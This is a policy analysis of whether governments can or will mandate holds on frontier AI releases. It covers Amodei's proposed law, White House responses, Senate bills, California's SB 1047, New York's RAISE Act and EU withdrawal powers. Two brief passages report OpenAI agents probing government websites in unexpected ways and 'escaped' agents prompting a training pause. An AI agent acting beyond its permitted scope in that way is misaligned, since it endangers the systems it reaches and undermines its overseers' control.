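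The pretraining delay could use up more of the American lead over China than either of the June holds did. Amodei puts that lead at no more than six to 12 months. If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for 42 days, and no other American company was level with it, the delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead. The 18-day hold on Fable 5 could have used up at most 10 per cent of a 180-day lead. These are worst cases, since Anthropic's researchers can keep working on other things while pretraining waits. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

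The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that delays do companies little financial harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any company that delays a release.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. It was the company's second pause in three months (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

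Voluntary delays can be used to argue for or against a law requiring them. A company that has already decided to wait loses little if a law makes it wait, and gains if the law also stops its rivals from overtaking it. But a senator who opposes regulation can cite the same delays as evidence that companies behave responsibly without being forced. Anthropic's changed scaling policy is a good counterargument, because companies can withdraw voluntary safety promises.

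### The power Amodei asked Congress for

In the November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run mandatory tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A speed limit would restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. The fifth part would control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

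Two of these parts could lead to a release hold. The testing rules would let the government block a release or even an internal training run, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). For the fifth part, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on research, but preferred to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. He thinks this gives companies a reason to make their models safer, whereas a limit on computing power would only slow them down. He suggested giving this job to CAISI's successor.

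Suppose such a law were in force when Corvid finished Magpie. Testers find that Magpie crosses the threshold for hacking and that its safeguards are easy to get around, so the agency places it under a mandatory release hold. Corvid spends two months building better classifiers, the testers fail to get past them, and Magpie goes on sale. But hospitals that were running old software when the hold began could still be running it when the hold ends, because the agency's review didn't cover them.

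If the agency had blocked Magpie's training instead, defenders would also have gained time, but they would not have had Magpie to help them find flaws. Parekh calls the combination of testing and thresholds "something close to a license to train". This only partly suits people who want holds for cyber readiness, because it is a stronger power than they need and is meant for a different danger.

Amodei also answered common objections. He called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He again asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, this time through a defined administrative process. He responded to the charge that AI companies seek regulation to protect themselves by saying that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes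 this reply in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He agrees with Amodei on liability but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Altman's support for limits is therefore compatible with his May 2025 view that releases should not require government approval. Of the companies that backed the September call, only Anthropic is known to have asked for a specific legal power to block a model.

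### Why Trump and Sacks refused

Trump rejected the September call within two days. Asked about it on 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. According to Stanciuc, who cites the Associated Press, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". The next day he phoned Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and called concern about AI a hoax while the audience listened. On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Garekar reports that he named one safeguard the country needed, a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

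David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, replied in more detail on X on 13 September. He wrote that he supported a company's decision to slow down if its unreleased models were frightening enough, but that it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to keep out newer ones. He also argued that the companies had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

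Sacks's terms are reasonable for a company acting alone, and Anthropic later did roughly what he described. They work less well for the joint slowdown Amodei wanted. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver. The companies did need permission to act together, and Sacks's post did not offer it. The argument about damages is also incomplete. A company can be sued for the harm its own model does, but if a hospital is attacked, it may be impossible to prove which model the attackers used, and paying damages afterward does not restore the operations the hospital had to cancel.

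On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, and six firms signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was pleased that the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

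The White House was also considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would be a large change for an administration that had chosen voluntary measures in June. Even so, compulsory audits would not delay a release unless someone could act on a bad result.

Trump and Sacks were answering a proposal to slow development. Their answers are strong evidence that neither wanted a law to do that, and they make a standing hold look unlikely while Trump is president. They are poor evidence about one-off holds, because the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, when Trump was also talking about leading China.

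### Three proposals for federal law

Some Republicans in Congress wanted stronger government oversight of advanced AI than the White House did. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill requiring the Energy Department to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, sponsored it with him. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Hawley supported Trump's June 2026 order but told reporters "I would go farther". He wanted Congress to make the voluntary reviews mandatory. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also asked for mandatory reviews.

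The bill, called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it takes part in the programme and hands over the material the department asks for. A developer that ignored the ban would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. However, a developer would not have to pass the tests to deploy its system. If Corvid gave the department Magpie's weights, it could launch Magpie even if the testers found serious dangers. The bill is therefore closer to compulsory early access than to a standing mandatory hold. It would also have the department recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could lead to a true hold.

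In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They also disliked that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

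A court hearing protects a company from a sudden letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but it also makes a hold for cyber readiness very hard to get. Government lawyers would have to show that a disaster was close, while the case for waiting is usually that thousands of organisations have not yet patched their systems and some will probably be attacked. A judge could accept all of that and still not find the danger imminent.

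| Proposal | What the government could stop | What would justify it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | Deployment of an advanced model | The developer did not take part in the evaluation programme | Introduced in the Senate but not law |
| Anthropic's draft, published October 2026 | A model that officials consider dangerous | A court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | A lobbying draft that Anthropic had promised to revise |
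| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Training or deployment | The model passes a capability threshold without matching safety and security | An essay, with no bill text |

Anthropic's position seems to have changed between October and the end of November. In the draft, the government has to persuade a judge before it can act. In the essay, a qualified agency applies a threshold, and Parekh notes that the agency could step in even without an imminent risk. The backlash may have led the company to change its position, or the draft may have reflected what it thought a Republican Congress would pass and the essay what it wanted. Amodei was also clearer than the draft about state laws, writing that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

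All three proposals could delay a release in some circumstances, but none includes the readiness test that a hold for cyber readiness would need.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Starting in January 2027, their leaders will control which bills come to a vote. Before the election, Garekar found that congressional leaders agreed something should be done but had no firm plans. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are now preparing a comprehensive AI bill and that some senators want a special committee on AI.

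Observers disagree about how much AI affected the midterm result. Johnson describes the election as defined in part by a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups funded by the industry did poorly and those favouring safety did well. How the campaign groups fared may affect a bill's chances more than voters' reasons do, because a senator who watched the industry spend heavily and lose has less to fear from opposing it next time.

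Without Trump's support, a bill would need two thirds of the votes in each house to override his veto, and Democrats cannot reach that number without Republicans. Hawley and Blackburn's support for mandatory evaluation shows that some Republicans are in favor, but two senators are far too few. The House's lopsided vote for the Remote Access Security Act is weak evidence of support for mandatory holds, because that bill restricts foreigners. Members who voted for it could easily oppose a law that keeps an American company from selling to Americans.

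A veto is also not certain. Trump has signed one order on AI security after first refusing to, and his staff have considered making the September accord binding. Democrats could attach a hold to a bill he would find hard to reject, such as the annual bill that authorises defence spending. He vetoed that bill in December 2020 over unrelated disputes, and Congress overrode him within ten days. But Democrats would have to want a hold enough to fight for it, and so far their leaders have promised only AI regulation in general.

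Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress. The election has made a standing hold easier to propose and debate, and has probably made a vote on mandatory testing likely, but the president would still have to sign any bill that Congress passed.

### What the polls ask

In a poll of US adults published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Republicans and most Democrats chose "too fast", so a Republican member of Congress who voted for a slowdown would not obviously be going against the party's voters.

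In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). People can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" without wanting any particular law.

An older Gallup survey is more useful because its question presented a trade-off. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. About 80 per cent preferred the rules. Trump had revoked Biden's order a few months before the survey, and his staff were writing the Action Plan at the time, so the administration chose acceleration against the stated preference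 of most of the public.

None of these polls included a question about whether the government should be able to hold back a finished model, or whether it should do so until important systems have been patched. It is hard to guess from the existing results how people would answer. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking about jobs, electricity bills or their children's homework, and a hold on Magpie would help with none of these. The same person might be annoyed to lose a product they already use, as Fable 5's customers did in June. The answers would also depend heavily on wording. A question that mentioned hospitals would probably get more support for a hold than one that mentioned China, and a fair question would have to mention both.

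The polls weaken the argument that a hold might be implausible because voters would punish politicians for slowing AI down. They also offer little sign that voters would reward politicians for doing so. Public concern is broad, but no poll shows how many people would change their vote over a release date. Members of Congress have more reason to respond to a small group that would change its vote than to a large majority that would vote the same way regardless.

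## Whether the 2025 shift was the cause

The common conclusion is that the acceleration posture, the policy of treating faster AI development as the main goal, made mandatory holds on model releases politically implausible. If the posture was the cause, governments without it should have found such holds much easier to adopt. Biden's administration is a poor test because its 2023 order gave no official the power to delay a release. California, New York and the European Union are better tests because legislators in all three voted for a way to keep a dangerous model off the market.

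### California's vetoed ban

In late August 2024, while Biden was still in office, California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". One such harm was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and some models adapted from them.

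The same published standard would have applied to every covered model, so this was a standing mandatory hold, although a loosely worded one. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the law.

The ban would also have depended partly on cyber readiness, although the bill did not use the term. Suppose Corvid Labs' model Magpie can write an exploit for the software that runs most of California's water pumps. The risk of a disaster is high until the pumps' operators patch the software, and much lower afterward. Corvid might have had to wait for the patches or build safeguards good enough to make them unnecessary. Corvid also could not have argued that a rival's large model would give attackers the same instructions, which is similar to the argument Anthropic used to defend Fable 5 in June 2026. The bill excused information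 that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but not if the only other sources were covered models.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, almost four months before Trump took office. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that it set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and mentioned the guidance the US AI Safety Institute was writing.

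Newsom did not mention China in his message, and the only race he mentioned was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". He rejected the view that California should leave national security risks to Washington, and wrote that the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He did not criticise the release ban itself. His main written objection was to how the bill selected models, and a bill that selected them by their tested hacking ability would have satisfied it.

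Newsom's veto message probably doesn't give all his reasons, though. The bill set off major lobbying campaigns by the technology industry, according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. The state's chamber of commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber 2024). Newsom began the message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. So the fear of losing a lead was already influencing AI policy in California under a Democratic governor and president, but the fear was of losing companies rather than of falling behind China.

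A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which has no ban on releases. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill before it passed by turning required safety protocols into "frontier AI frameworks", which only large developers must write, and by lightening the reporting duties of companies that make less than $500 million. The simpler explanation for the missing ban is that the same governor had just vetoed one, though SB 53 also came after the federal shift, so its timing fits the claim that the federal posture made holds on releases implausible. Another California State Assembly analysis from 2025 warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities made a sudden leap.

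### What New York dropped

The federal shift did not stop New York's legislature from passing a release ban in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked Biden's order. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred the biggest AI companies from releasing any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction, which might have kept a model off the market.

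The ban was weaker against hacking than California's. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but only if it came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed what would be a crime with "no meaningful human intervention". An attack on a hospital network could count if Magpie broke in on its own, but probably not if a criminal asked Magpie for an exploit and then launched the attack personally.

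Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, spent the autumn deciding what to do with the bill. Her redraft removed the ban, according to a person familiar with the negotiations cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). It also removed detailed safety standards and a duty to report security incidents. The version she signed eight days later restored the reporting duty, with a 72-hour deadline, but not the ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the negotiators cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law does not require an annual audit either.

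Hochul's side gave consistency with California as its reason. A statement in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes the law as building on California's framework to create "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. If that was the real reason, New York dropped the ban largely because a 2024 veto had left California without one. Industry pressure is another possible reason. MultiState had predicted a lobbying campaign as large as the one against SB 1047.

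### What Europe can do and Britain can't

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, the same month that California's legislature passed SB 1047. The Act's *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission, the EU's executive, "request" that a company restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can back this request with a fine of up to three per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that three per cent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

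A withdrawal comes at the end of a series of steps. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then request changes or a restriction. Before making that request, it may open a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic got its models back in June 2026 by making promises to Lutnick, but no published procedure governed that negotiation.

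The power took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "cyber offence" among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, in response to a question about escaped OpenAI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents.

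The Commission had not gone that far by late November, when it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarised an open letter urging the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, to ensure full enforcement of the rules, up to removing models from the market. Four months is too short to conclude much from this. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal talks its "first tool of choice". Christoph notes that early cases under the EU's law on large online platforms produced no fines in their first year, and that the AI Office has a small staff for its task.

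The European power would also be awkward to use for delaying a release until cyber defenders are ready. Article 93 contains no test of whether hospitals or power companies have installed their patches. It lets the Commission restrict a model on the market, and lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the article from covering testing before release. If they are right, the Commission could pull Magpie from sale but would have less control over what Corvid does with it before release.

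Britain has no similar power. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to provide, which gives it early access but no control over release dates. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. Britain is an imperfect comparison because its government also declined to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025. Still, it employs some of the world's best testers of AI hacking and has managed without this power, so concern about the danger doesn't automatically lead to a hold.

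### The campaign against state laws

If the 2025 shift prevented holds on model releases outside Washington, it did so most directly through federal pressure on the states. Republicans in Congress first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. They tried again in November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order against state AI laws on 11 December. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

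Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, but an executive order can make one expensive to keep. By the time Trump signed the order, though, there were almost no release holds left for him to block. Newsom had vetoed one 14 months earlier, and Axios reported that Hochul's redraft had dropped the other on the day of the order.

Pressure from Washington may have made Hochul more cautious, but the evidence that it made her remove the ban is thin. She might have seen the order coming and removed the ban to make New York a smaller target, since Republicans had been openly looking for ways to override state laws for months. But a week after the order, she signed the rest of the RAISE Act, and its reporting duties, fines and new oversight office were all open to the same lawsuits and funding cuts. If she had mainly been afraid of Washington, she could have vetoed the whole bill.

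The campaign later moved in a direction that its first supporters probably didn't want. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that addressed this complaint. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

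That combination makes sense as a bargain. Companies want one set of rules instead of fifty, and a bill that overrides state laws needs Democratic votes in the Senate, so Democrats can ask for federal control in return. The exchange might even be good for supporters of holds, because the RAISE Act applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, whereas a federal power would cover the whole country. The attempt to override state rules has therefore led to one of the more serious proposals for a national release hold.

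### What the rival explanations predict

Several other things might have kept mandatory holds off the books, and each would leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration posture | Holds are within reach before January 2025 and out of reach afterwards | Poorly. California's ban failed before, New York's legislature passed one after, and the administration imposed a hold in 2026 |
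| No statute | No standing federal hold under any president, and improvised use of other laws in an emergency | Well, but it doesn't explain why Congress never passed a statute |
| Industry influence | Politicians of both parties drop bans where AI companies are strong, and policy moves when the companies disagree | Well in California and in the White House's handling of the 2026 order; less well in Europe |
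| A divided Congress | Congress passes neither a hold nor an override of state laws, so presidents and states act alone | Well |
| Difficulty of defining readiness | Even governments that want control write tests of the model, not of the world's defences | Well everywhere, including Europe |

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, so "divided" here means divided over substance, not between the chambers. The division hindered both sides, as senators rejected part of the acceleration agenda when they voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, and the same Congress gave safety advocates nothing either.

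Industry influence would explain the most cases, but it doesn't easily explain Europe, which kept the power to withdraw a model even though the companies lobbied there too. One possible reason is that Europe has few frontier developers of its own, so a ban would harm it less than it would harm California. China hosts such companies and still has pre-release rules, so hosting them doesn't by itself prevent a government from adopting controls, though a one-party state is much less exposed to lobbying than California's government is.

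The difficulty of defining readiness explains why nearly every proposal, in Europe and America, makes release depend on the risk the model poses or on the developer's safeguards. Legislators can quickly write "unreasonable risk" into a bill and leave its meaning to the courts, whereas agreeing on which water companies must install which patches would take years. That difficulty can't be why Newsom vetoed SB 1047, because the bill had no readiness test.

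These explanations can all be true at once, which makes it harder to defend the claim that the 2025 shift made federal holds unlikely. If industry pressure and a deadlocked Congress were already enough to prevent a hold in 2024, the 2025 posture changed little at first. It could still matter later. If Congress passed a hold in 2027, Trump's veto might be the only remaining obstacle, and the posture would then be the reason the hold failed. That would explain why holds stayed unlikely, but it would not show that the 2025 shift made them so.

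### Why policy moved in spring 2026

Between April and June 2026, the White House opposed the wider spread of one model, set up a review for others and forced two offline. Over the same period, Trump kept talking about being ahead of China, Congress passed no statute and nobody produced a definition of readiness. Since these conditions didn't change, they can't explain the change in White House policy, which must have had another cause.

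The industry's position did change, and Trump signed the June order once he felt that enough companies accepted it. That change explains the order fairly well. It only partly explains the export-control letter ten days later, because although a warning from Amazon prompted the letter, Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, opposed it.

All of these changes came after a change in the models themselves. Once Anthropic had published what Mythos Preview could do, officials could argue over test results instead of forecasts. Newsom had asked for this kind of evidence in 2024, when he wrote that rules must be based on "empirical evidence and science". The sudden leap that the California analysts had worried about had also happened, while no American release ban was in force.

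The European Commission reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model at about the same time as the US government, though it was not trying to win a race with China. It pressed Anthropic for access, and IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a spokesman promising to obtain it, if needed, once the Commission's powers began in August. The two governments had very different attitudes to regulation, yet both became more demanding over the same few months, so the attitude of either one does not easily explain the change.

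The 2025 shift did affect the form of the American response, since Sacks and Trump cited China as a reason to resist even a voluntary review. A White House with different priorities might have asked Congress to make review mandatory, although it would still have had to deal with the same companies and the same Senate.

Evidence of danger doesn't fully explain the holds either. If it were enough by itself, the government should have held back each more capable model, but it has not announced a hold since GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July. This may be partly because Google and Anthropic chose to hold models back themselves in the autumn, which left officials with fewer holds to order.
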